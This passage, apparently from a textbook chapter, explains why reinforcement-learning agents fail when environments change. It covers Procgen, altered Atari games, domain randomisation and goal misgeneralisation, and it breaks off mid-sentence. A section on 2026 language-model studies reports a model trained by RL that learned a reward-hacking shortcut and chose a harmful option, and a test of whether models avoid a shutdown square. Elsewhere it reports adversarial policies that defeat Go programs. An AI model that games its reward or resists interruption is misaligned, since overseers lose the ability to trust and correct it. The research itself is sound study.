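Here s is a state the agent visited during training, and a is the action it took there. ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change in the weights that raises the probability of this action fastest. A(s, a), the advantage, is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy usually gets from that state. The update makes an action more probable when its advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative.

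The average covers only the states the agent visits. If the parcel robot never meets a wet box in its simulator, how it would grip one never affects its reward. The policy still produces a grip for wet boxes, because the same weights handle every box, but that grip is a by-product of practice on dry ones. Practice can also become narrower as the agent improves, because a robot that has stopped dropping parcels no longer practises recovering them.

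An agent can succeed with a memorized sequence of actions if the environment never varies. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues showed this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using the 16 games of Procgen. They gave agents the levels of each game in a fixed order and ended the episode at the first failure. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the levels, scores collapsed because the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

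For years the standard tests could not reveal this problem because, as Kirk and colleagues note, RL researchers usually evaluated a policy in the same environment where it had trained, whereas supervised learning keeps test examples separate. Policies often failed when someone changed the environment slightly, or changed only the random seed that sets the starting state. Atari benchmarks added some randomness, for instance by making the console repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. This prevents an agent from succeeding by replaying a fixed list of actions, but the agent still sees nearly the same screens in every game. After deployment the agent usually stops receiving rewards, so nothing corrects habits that suit only the training environment unless the developers keep training it.

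### New levels of a familiar game

Cobbe and colleagues also measured how much variety an agent needs. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels from each game's full range. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so an agent with 100 levels averaged 2 million steps on each, and one with 10,000 levels averaged only 20,000.

Agents trained on a small set of levels scored far better on those levels than on new ones in almost all games. They needed up to 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In many games, once the training set had passed a certain size, agents with more levels also scored higher in training. Supervised models commonly do worse on their training data as the set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think a wide mixture of levels works as a natural curriculum, in which skills from easier levels help with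 harder ones. Larger networks also learned faster and generalised better.

Four years later, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reported that leading algorithms such as PPO still had significant gaps in all 16 games. Yet Procgen is a mild test, because the same generator produces the training and test levels. The gap therefore measures overfitting to a sample of levels, and a small gap does not show how well an algorithm would do on levels that the generator cannot produce. A new level can also change the layout, graphics and starting positions at once, so researchers cannot tell from a low score which change caused it. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining generated levels with factors that researchers can vary separately.

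### Easier versions of Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) changed specific features of Atari games, mostly in ways that made the games easier. If an agent does worse in an easier game, added difficulty cannot be the reason. Their tool, HackAtari, can freeze an enemy, recolour a player or remove a hazard by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. They took agents trained on the original games, mostly for 200 million frames, and tested them without further training on 32 variations of 17 games.

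They also recruited people to play 15 of the games and one variation of each, and analysed the results of 128 participants. Each person practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played its variation for 15. The table gives typical scores before and after the change for people and for two common RL algorithms.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
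| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

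In Pong, a shortcut causes such a failure. In the original game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position indicates the ball's height. Agents learn to rely on the paddle, so they miss the ball when the paddle stops moving. Maps of the screen regions that most influence an agent don't reveal this, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would also watch. Researchers had to change the game to expose the shortcut.

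Some changes that hurt an agent's performance are hard for a person to see. Moving the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right cut the score of DQN, an older algorithm, from 4,173 to 475. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from raw pixels, still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games that people also played, while people improved on 13 of the 15. In the shooting game StarGunner, however, several agents scored far higher once the flying enemies stood still.

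The comparison favours people in some ways. They could learn during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. They had also had more practice by then, which may account for some of their gains. The sample instruction page for Freeway includes a note that all the cars have stopped. A fairer comparison might narrow the gap, but these advantages cannot explain why an agent that scored 13,525 in Kangaroo scored nothing after the dangers disappeared. The failure was partly one of goals as well as skill, because agents had learned to go after enemies rather than rescue the young kangaroo.

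Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. Colour changes had little effect on most of them. In the altered Pong, an agent that saw only the outlined objects scored 12, while the pixel-based agent that used the same algorithm scored −15. Agents built from decision trees lost less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to the gameplay caused large losses for all the object-based agents. A list of objects protects an agent from a change of colour because its designers removed the colour information in advance, just as a planner can ignore names because its designers removed the information in them.

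### An unfamiliar opponent

In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the environment. Strong Go programs train by playing against copies of themselves, which is called self-play. This may not expose every serious weakness, even though the opponent improves along with the agent.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Its training took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. The new program is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat, but its unusual play leads KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help, and the strategy also worked against other leading programs.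 Searching more positions per move helped KataGo, but it still lost 72 per cent of games when it searched ten million.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: extra training on positions like those in the known attack, nine rounds of training an attacker and the defender in turn, and a different type of neural network. The two kinds of extra training worked well against attackers the defender had already faced, but none of the three defences withstood newly trained ones. After the nine rounds, a new attacker trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender won 81 per cent of games. The defence did make attacks harder, and the same attacker won only 4 per cent of games when the defender searched eight times as many positions.

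Changing the network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way may rarely steer the game towards positions that both misjudge. If so, the weakness is another case of the problem of unvisited states, this time in a program that beats the best human players.

### Domain randomisation

The main remedy is to vary the training environment deliberately. Domain randomisation gives the environment new properties in every episode. For the parcel robot it would work like this:

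1. Engineers list properties that may differ in the warehouse, such as the weight of a parcel, the strength of the pump and the position of the camera, and choose a range for each.
2. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws a value from every range.
3. The robot sorts parcels under these conditions and collects its points.
4. The training algorithm updates the policy after a batch of episodes, and the next batch gets new values.

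Training now looks for the policy that maximizes an average over conditions as well as outcomes:

E over c ~ p of ( E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … | c ] )

Here c stands for the conditions of one episode and p for the distribution the simulator draws them from. A memorized sequence of actions will fail under many of these conditions. If the real warehouse's conditions fall within the simulator's ranges, they are like one more draw from the simulator, so the robot faces no distribution shift.

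The ranges can be wide. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) describes a robot hand that learns to move an object to a chosen position and orientation. Some of its training conditions were:

| Property | Values in training |
|---|---|
| Mass of the object | 10 to 100 grams |
| Size of the object | 97.5 to 102.5 per cent of normal |
| Friction | Half to twice the normal value |
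| Strength with which the joints correct their position | Half to twice the normal value |
| Typical error in the object's measured position | 10 millimetres in each direction |
| Delay of that measurement | 0 to 150 milliseconds |
| Missing measurements | 3 per cent of steps, with the last one kept in use |

The variations in the first four rows prepare the policy for differences in physics, and those in the other three prepare it for an imperfect camera system. Policies that work from images also need variety in appearance. *DexMani* (2026) varied the object's colour, the direction of the light and the camera's position between episodes for a robot hand that rotates objects. It also varied brightness and contrast in every frame. The researchers then ran the policy on a real hand without further training.

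Some variations help more than others. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Varying the camera's position and the height of the table improved success on real robots more than varying the background, the lighting or stray objects on the table. Varying everything together worked best. Varying conditions in every frame instead of once per episode also helped, raising real-world success by roughly 3 to 8 per cent for the background and the camera position.

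Wider ranges eventually stop helping. *AffordSim* (2026) tested policies on a real robot that had to put a banana on a plate. The policies were trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, on demonstrations from a randomized simulator. In the real tests, the objects' positions varied within a 10-centimetre window. The best policy succeeded in 10 per cent of trials after training with fixed positions, 30 per cent with a 10-centimetre window, 50 per cent with a 20-centimetre window and 40 per cent with a 30-centimetre window. Each figure rests on ten trials, so the last two results differ by only one trial. The two wider windows also came with more demonstrations, which may explain part of the rise, but the first two settings used 300 each.

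### Widening the ranges automatically

Training across a wide range of conditions can make a task too hard to learn from scratch. An untrained agent with a weak pump, a slippery parcel and a crooked camera almost never earns a reward, so it has little success to learn from. An automatic curriculum solves this by starting with narrow ranges, or a single fixed environment, and widening them when the agent succeeds often enough. The agent then spends most of its practice on conditions that are difficult but manageable, and engineers don't have to guess in advance how much variation it can handle.

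At the AI company OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues used one such method, automatic domain randomisation, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Other curricula select whole levels, such as those where the agent's score is furthest below the best achievable. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method whose curriculum also includes opponents. It chooses environments and opponents in pairs because the two interact.

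### Adjusting within an episode

Domain randomisation rewards good average performance, which can lead to a poor compromise. Suppose the parcel robot cannot sense how strong its pump is. Fast swings earn 10 points a minute with a strong pump, but with a weak one the robot drops everything and earns none. Slow swings earn 6 points a minute with either pump. An episode lasts ten minutes.

If the pump is weak in half the training episodes, always swinging fast earns an average of 50 points and always swinging slowly earns 60. A policy without memory therefore learns to swing slowly and wastes much of a strong pump's capacity. If the pump is weak in only a fifth of the episodes, always swinging fast earns an average of 80, so the policy learns to swing fast. It then scores nothing whenever the pump is weak, even though its training included weak pumps.

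A policy with memory can do better. It swings fast for the first minute and slows down if parcels fall. This earns 100 points with a strong pump and 54 with a weak one. The average is 77 if both are equally common and about 91 if a fifth of the pumps are weak. The memory is usually a list of numbers that the network updates at every step and uses as an input at the next. Training adjusts the weights so that these numbers record whatever helps predict a good action, such as a recent drop. The numbers keep changing during deployment, so the robot can respond to the current pump without receiving any reward.

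The agent learns to use its memory this way only if conditions varied in training and its observations contain clues about those conditions, and even then the approach may not work. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites an earlier experiment in which RL², a method that trains a network with memory to adapt to new tasks, failed to generalise on simplified Procgen games.

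### OpenAI's robot hand and its successors

OpenAI's 2019 robot hand combined symbolic AI, supervised learning and reinforcement learning. Akkaya and colleagues trained its networks entirely in simulation and then ran them on a real five-fingered hand, which had to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube without dropping it. Ordinary software can work out which faces to turn, so the hard part was handling the cube. The simulator varied properties such as the cube's size, its mass and its friction against the fingers. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the training amounted to 13,000 years of experience.

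The hand solved the cube in 60 per cent of attempts when the scramble took 15 face rotations to undo, and in 20 per cent when it took 26. An attempt failed if the hand dropped the cube or stalled. If every rotation in an attempt carried the same risk, the hand's success rate per rotation would be about 97 per cent for the shorter scrambles and 94 per cent for the longer ones. The hand was therefore unreliable over a long task even though it was fairly reliable at each step.

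The robot hand also coped with conditions that were not in the simulator. The news article *Cube Controversy* reports that it could work the cube while wearing a glove or with two fingers tied together, and OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) adds that it could do so while someone prodded it with a stuffed giraffe. Akkaya and colleagues saw clear signs that the networks with memory were adapting during use. OpenAI's analysis found that patterns in the memory corresponded to particular behaviours. One pattern, for example, indicated that the hand was about to rotate the top face. That pattern alone is evidence that the network was planning its next move, but it does not show that the network had worked out the friction or the cube's weight.

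The approach has since spread unevenly. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that simulation-trained RL is widely used in industry for walking robots, but says that moving an object within a robot's hand "remains challenging and not fully addressed". Most working robots still have simple grippers with two parallel jaws. The paper's method combines randomisation with a better simulator. Its developers simulated touch, calibrated the relation between each motor's current and its turning force, and then modelled the remaining uncertainty in the motors. Measuring a property accurately lets engineers randomise it over a narrower range, so the policy has to compromise less between different values.

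### What the ranges leave out

Randomisation prepares a system only for changes that resemble conditions its designers can simulate. Nobody had simulated a glove, but the glove probably changed the friction and the contact between fingers and cube in ways that resembled some of the simulated conditions. A parcel robot might cope with wet cardboard in the same way if its training included weak suction. Varying the pump, the camera and the parcels' weight in training would not prepare it for a new bin for lithium batteries, because the new bin changes the rule about where parcels belong.

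Engineers therefore have to list the properties that may change, which is a version of the qualification problem. An omission from this list does less harm than a missing precondition in a hand-written rule, since one range can cover the effects of many causes, but the list is just as impossible to complete. Language models can now help to write it. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compares one such method, DrEureka, with hand-tuned and automatically widened ranges. But a range can only vary a property that the simulator represents.

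Learning the simulator from recorded data does not remove the limit either. Jeen points out that such simulators are always approximate and can be badly wrong about situations outside their data. An agent trained in one may learn to exploit effects that do not exist in the real world.

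## Agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal

An agent that earns little reward in a new environment may have lost its skill, or it may be using that skill to pursue the wrong goal. If someone knocks the parcel robot's real camera out of line, the robot may drop every box. But suppose the fragile bin always stood at the left end of the row in the simulator, and someone moves the real one to the right. The robot may still grip each vase securely and carry it smoothly, but put it in whichever bin is now at the left end.

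*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. The paper defines this as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one used in training.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

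To make "appears to pursue" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what an agent did. One explanation is that the system is an agent aiming at some goal R. The other is that it is a device, which reacts to its immediate surroundings by a fixed rule d and aims at nothing. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) · η(R)

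p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) · η(d)

Here η is the probability given to each goal or rule in advance, and p(τ|R) is the probability of the trajectory if the system is aiming at R. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average.

An experiment tested this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each square was a possible goal, and a device's move depended on the type of square in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

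| Behaviour | As an agent | As a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The test separates the second row, a wrong goal, from the third, a lost skill. But the researchers generated these paths from simple recipes, so the result confirms that the arithmetic works but doesn't show that trained networks fall neatly into the two groups. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that it is hard to write a sensible list of possible goals. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the researchers never formally define "low reward".

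Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for this failure. First, training must be varied enough to produce real skill, because an agent that has only memorized a list of moves loses its competence when the environment changes. Second, there must be a proxy, another reward that is correlated with the intended one in training but not later. Both conditions are common in practice, but an agent may still learn the intended goal when both hold. The researchers expect the agent to learn the proxy instead when it is easier to detect or gives reward more often. Domain randomisation therefore helps to create the first condition, and removes the second only if it varies whatever links the proxy to the intended reward.

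### The coin, the gem and the keys

CoinRun is a Procgen game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made them miss the coin much less often.

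An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it quite often, because the coin may lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50 per cent. The 3.63-point difference may come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive rather than from pursuing the coin. A better baseline is the same agent with the coin made invisible. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this and found that the agent's reward was nearly the same as with a visible coin.

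In one maze experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding mazes where the only way to the gem led through the line. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem counts as pursuing the wrong goal only if the designers wanted lines.

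In the third experiment, collecting keys was an imperfect proxy for the reward even in training. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

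### Correct rewards do not prevent it

This failure differs from a badly written reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates goal misspecification, where the stated goal is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one, from goal misgeneralisation, where the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. The agent's score helps to tell them apart, because an agent that exploits a badly written reward scores well on it, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly on a reward that correctly describes what its designers wanted.

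Shah and colleagues found a clear example in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, and it received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it was often accompanied by a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. When Shah and colleagues substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed it through the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly, even though its observations included its past rewards. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and achieved little. This loss of skill did less damage than following the wrong bot.

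An agent's own success can also change the conditions it faces. In another of their experiments, an agent collected apples for a reward and could pick up shields against monsters. One agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present and shields were worth having. In episodes of 200 steps, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps had practised without monsters and did not make this mistake. The rewards were correct in both cases. Shields were rarely useless in the short episodes, so an agent that always preferred them still did well in training.

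### Whether a goal is more than a shortcut

A sceptic could argue that a "goal" here is just a shortcut, since the CoinRun agent relied on the right-hand end of the level just as the cow and camel classifier relied on the background. Shah and colleagues partly agree. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation covers any learning system and does not require the system to represent a goal internally. One of their examples is a classifier that called skin lesions malignant when the photograph included a ruler, and they describe its goal as detecting rulers.

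Langosco and colleagues defend the distinction for RL in particular. An RL problem separates how the environment responds to actions from which outcomes earn a reward. Skill roughly corresponds to the first and the goal to the second. Moving the coin changes where the reward is but not how running and jumping work. A classifier has no such division, since a single function turns the photograph into the answer. But a policy network is also a single function, from the screen to an action, so experiments are needed to show whether its behaviour divides in the same way as the problem.

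One experiment supports the sceptic who doubts that these agents have goals. PPO trains a policy, the "actor", together with a "critic" that predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall in CoinRun permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood at the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor moved on through the wall all 114 times it got there. No single goal describes both the actor and the critic, and moving right is so simple that a device without goals could do it.

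An agent's choice of the yellow gem may also reflect which colour channel it relies on, rather than a goal of reaching yellow objects. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. The agents received images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow on a screen combines red and green, so an agent could find the yellow line by either channel. Most agents chose the gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem. The agents differed only in the random numbers that set their initial weights and training levels. How strongly an agent favoured a green line over a red one accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often it chose the gem, so an arbitrary choice of channel explains much of the apparent preference for colour. Accidents also affected the results, because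 an agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20 per cent of the time.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides evidence for the other view. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then recorded which object each agent reached first in mazes with 276 different pairs. For each agent, they used the results from some of the pairs to fit a score for every object. In 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach first more often, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Training did not require the agents to be this consistent. Goals from a first stage of training also still affected choices after a second stage with a different goal. Shape mattered more than colour in these mazes, which is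 another reason not to infer a general rule from the yellow gem.

A shortcut is best used to explain an agent's behaviour, and a goal to predict it. Reliance on the colour channel explains why the agent heads for the gem, while "reach the gem" predicts what it will do in a new maze. The goal description is useful because a skilled agent can find a new route to the wrong place, and more practice at finding routes will not correct that. Its usefulness does not show that the network contains a goal as a separate part.

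### Training against the worst regret

Adding training levels that separate the goal from the proxy works, but if these levels are rare, the agent may learn little from them under ordinary training. For example, if a coin is worth 1 point and lies away from the wall in 1 per cent of training levels, an agent that always runs to the wall, and never touches the coin by accident in those levels, still averages 0.99 points per level. Learning to pursue the coin would add only 0.01 points.

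| Agent | Average score in training | Score when the coin is at the wall | Score when the coin is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the coin | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs to the wall | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

Training rarely finds the exact optimum. If it stops within 0.02 points of the best possible average score, it can produce the agent that runs to the wall. That agent would score nothing in a new environment where the coin is always somewhere else.

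Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, replace the average with regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to make this worst case as small as possible:

minimize over policies π: max over levels θ of [ best score on θ − score of π on θ ]

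The adversary would give the agent that runs to the wall only levels where the coin has been moved, and its regret on those levels is 1. An agent that goes to the coin has a regret of 0 on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training brings the worst-case regret down to 0.02 or less, the agent scores at least 0.98 wherever the coin is.

The researchers proved both halves of this argument in general. When the share of separating levels is no larger than the tolerance of training, some policy that pursues the proxy has a high enough average score to satisfy training. This shows that the failure is possible, not that training will choose that policy. By contrast, if a policy's worst-case regret is within the tolerance of the lowest possible, its average score is within the same tolerance of the best possible under any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes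 that the agent can observe which level it is in. If it cannot, the guarantee must allow for regret that no policy could avoid.

Practical methods fell short of the theorem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three grid games: cheese in the corner of a maze, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. With ordinary domain randomisation, agents pursued the proxy until separating levels made up about 10 per cent of training in the corner and keys games, and about 1 per cent in the dish game. The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun therefore does not apply generally. The regret-based methods, which store levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly, all succeeded in the corner game with 1 per cent separating levels.

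Most versions still failed when separating levels were very rare, because an adversary cannot repeat a level it has never found. ACCEL, the most flexible method, also makes small changes to stored levels, but in the main tests these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. When its changes could do this, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original training levels included no separating ones.

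The second weakness was in estimating regret, which requires the best possible score on a level. The practical version instead used the agent's highest score so far on that level. In keys and chests, an agent seldom did well by chance on levels with few chests, so its estimated regret there was small and the adversary passed over the levels the agent most needed. ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in that game. When the best possible score was calculated exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three games, even with one separating level in 100,000.

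The method also needs a correct reward on the unusual levels, which designers may not have. Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement with ACE, their company's proprietary method. ACE compared CoinRun's training levels with 50 new levels without reward information and produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person chose between them. After more training with the chosen reward, the agent collected the moved coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The agent had practised in the new conditions, so this result shows adaptation, not zero-shot generalisation.

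In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, as the supervisor. It suggested moving the cheese around the maze and then judged pairs of the agent's attempts. They trained a reward model on these judgements and used it for the last third of the agent's training, in the original mazes. This helped with seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear, but not when the cheese was always in the same corner. In those mazes, an agent heading for the corner behaves identically to one heading for the cheese, so any reward model would give both the same reward.

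### Evidence from language models in 2026

The closest counterpart to CoinRun is an experiment on models that answer questions. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models by RL on 1,266 multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but always choosing A earned as much reward as solving the problems. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

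Llama 3.1 8B was 82 per cent accurate after training with shuffled answers. After training with the correct answer always at A, it was 31 per cent accurate and chose A 94 per cent of the time. Models often kept the ability to work out the right answer. A second language model judged that Qwen2.5 3B's reasoning supported the right answer but its final choice was wrong in 66 per cent of cases after training with the answer always at A, compared with 6 per cent after shuffled training. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, put these figures at 19 per cent and almost zero. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters mostly did not learn the shortcut, but Llama 3.1 8B did, so size alone does not prevent it.

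The habit of choosing option A could spread to other questions. On one prompt that offered a harmful option and honest work, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose the harmful option in 84 per cent of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. More training with shuffled answers removed the habit from some models, but much of it remained in others.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a more extreme case. They fine-tuned a small model to respond either as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, or as "Bob", who does the reverse. RL on questions labelled A raised accuracy on them from 40 to 63 per cent, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero. The model had learned to behave as Alice, and so refused questions labelled B even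 though RL had not included any. Since the researchers had put both characters into the model, the result proves that such a failure can happen but does not show how often it does.

Evidence about language models that act in an environment is less direct. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigated small grids. The model picked up a key in 17 per cent of runs when there was no door to open. This resembles the key-collecting agent, but the model still reached its goal in 98.9 per cent of runs. Nobody had trained it on this task, so the experiment cannot show that a particular reward caused the behaviour.

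A language model's behaviour can also mislead observers about its goal. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested whether models would avoid a square that could shut them down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored as a model that accepts interruption, but its reasoning text showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect. In another grid, which tested changed conditions, GPT-5-mini scored badly because of a loss of skill, as it misjudged its position relative to a gap in the lava.

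## Learning that continues after deployment

Most of the systems described so far stop learning before anyone uses them. Their makers try to prepare them for change by writing more rules, collecting more varied examples or widening the range of conditions in a simulator. The RL researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver argue that a system copes with change best if it keeps learning from its own experience for as long as it runs. Researchers call this continual learning.

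### The case for learning throughout life

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that any fixed system can become "maladapted" to the world around it, for example when a part breaks or a pandemic changes how people behave. An agent that keeps learning could find a way round the broken part. They want agents to have one long stream of actions and observations, lasting months or years, instead of short conversations from which they retain nothing.

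Sutton argues that an agent cannot be fully prepared in advance. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he reasons that the world contains many other agents and is therefore far more complex than any one of them. An agent's picture of the world can then only be a rough approximation, which the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. In an earlier interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he gave the everyday example of people in a new job, who become useful by learning the habits of particular colleagues and clients, which nobody could have taught them beforehand.

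Sonya Huang, who interviewed Sutton for Sequoia, objected that several newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, with good results. Khurram Javed, Sutton's business partner, replied that engineers had to build those simulators, find out where they differed from real roads and correct them. He would rather have the agent learn its own model of the world and correct it from experience. In replying this way, Javed accepted that simulation works where a company can afford the engineers.

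Huang also pointed out that language models already pick up information about their users during use. Sutton answered that the models' weights never change. Silver and Sutton are less strict in their paper, where they count adaptation "by any means", including a model's use of feedback in its context (the text it is currently processing).

The paper's main example is AlphaProof, a program that started from about a hundred thousand formal mathematical proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaProof shows how far a system can go beyond its initial examples, but the rules of proof did not change. The case for lifelong learning as a response to change still rests mostly on argument. Whether lifelong learning works depends on how well a system can notice a change, get feedback, try new actions safely and update its weights without damaging them.

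### Noticing a change, and learning what works now

Sudden changes are much easier to notice than slow ones. Suppose a warehouse checks 1,000 sorted parcels a day and finds about 20 in the wrong bin, a count that typically varies by four or five through chance alone. If the error rate doubles overnight, the count jumps to about 40, well outside that variation, but if the doubling takes a year, the expected count rises by only one every 18 days, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

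Some methods for protecting old skills need to know when one task ends and the next begins. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, point out that gradual change has no such moment, and no clear line between old and new experience. An agent can avoid this problem by learning all the time, but then flaws in its updates have more time to build up.

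The agent also needs feedback on the new conditions. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measured consequences, because experts who judge an action in advance may undervalue a good new idea. For example, a fitness assistant's reward could depend on the user's heart rate and sleep. But someone has to arrange the measurement. The parcel robot would need a second scanner at the bins or a record of customers' complaints.

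Finally, an agent learns little about actions it never tries, and some of those actions do damage. Suppose the robot's usual grip drops 1 per cent of vases and a new grip drops 2 per cent. The robot needs about 2,300 lifts with each grip to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and it would drop about 46 vases while testing the worse one. Engineers can run the trials in a simulator, but the simulator may not include the change that made new learning necessary. They can also allow only small departures from the usual behaviour, which limits both the damage and what the agent can learn.

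Too little exploration may even disturb the learning itself. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, analysed PPO policies that draw each action at random around a mean μ with a spread σ. For a single action a, the slope of log π with respect to μ is

(a − μ) / σ²

The distance a − μ is typically about as large as the spread σ, so the slope is about 1/σ and the curvature is 1/σ². The spread can shrink too early in training. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the slope grows tenfold and the curvature a hundredfold, so an update of the usual size can overshoot badly. The researchers prove similar relations for whole networks under some conditions.

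### Catastrophic forgetting

In catastrophic forgetting, training on new data overwrites old skills. A model with two weights is enough to show how. Suppose the robot sets its gripping force to

force = w₁ + w₂ · wet

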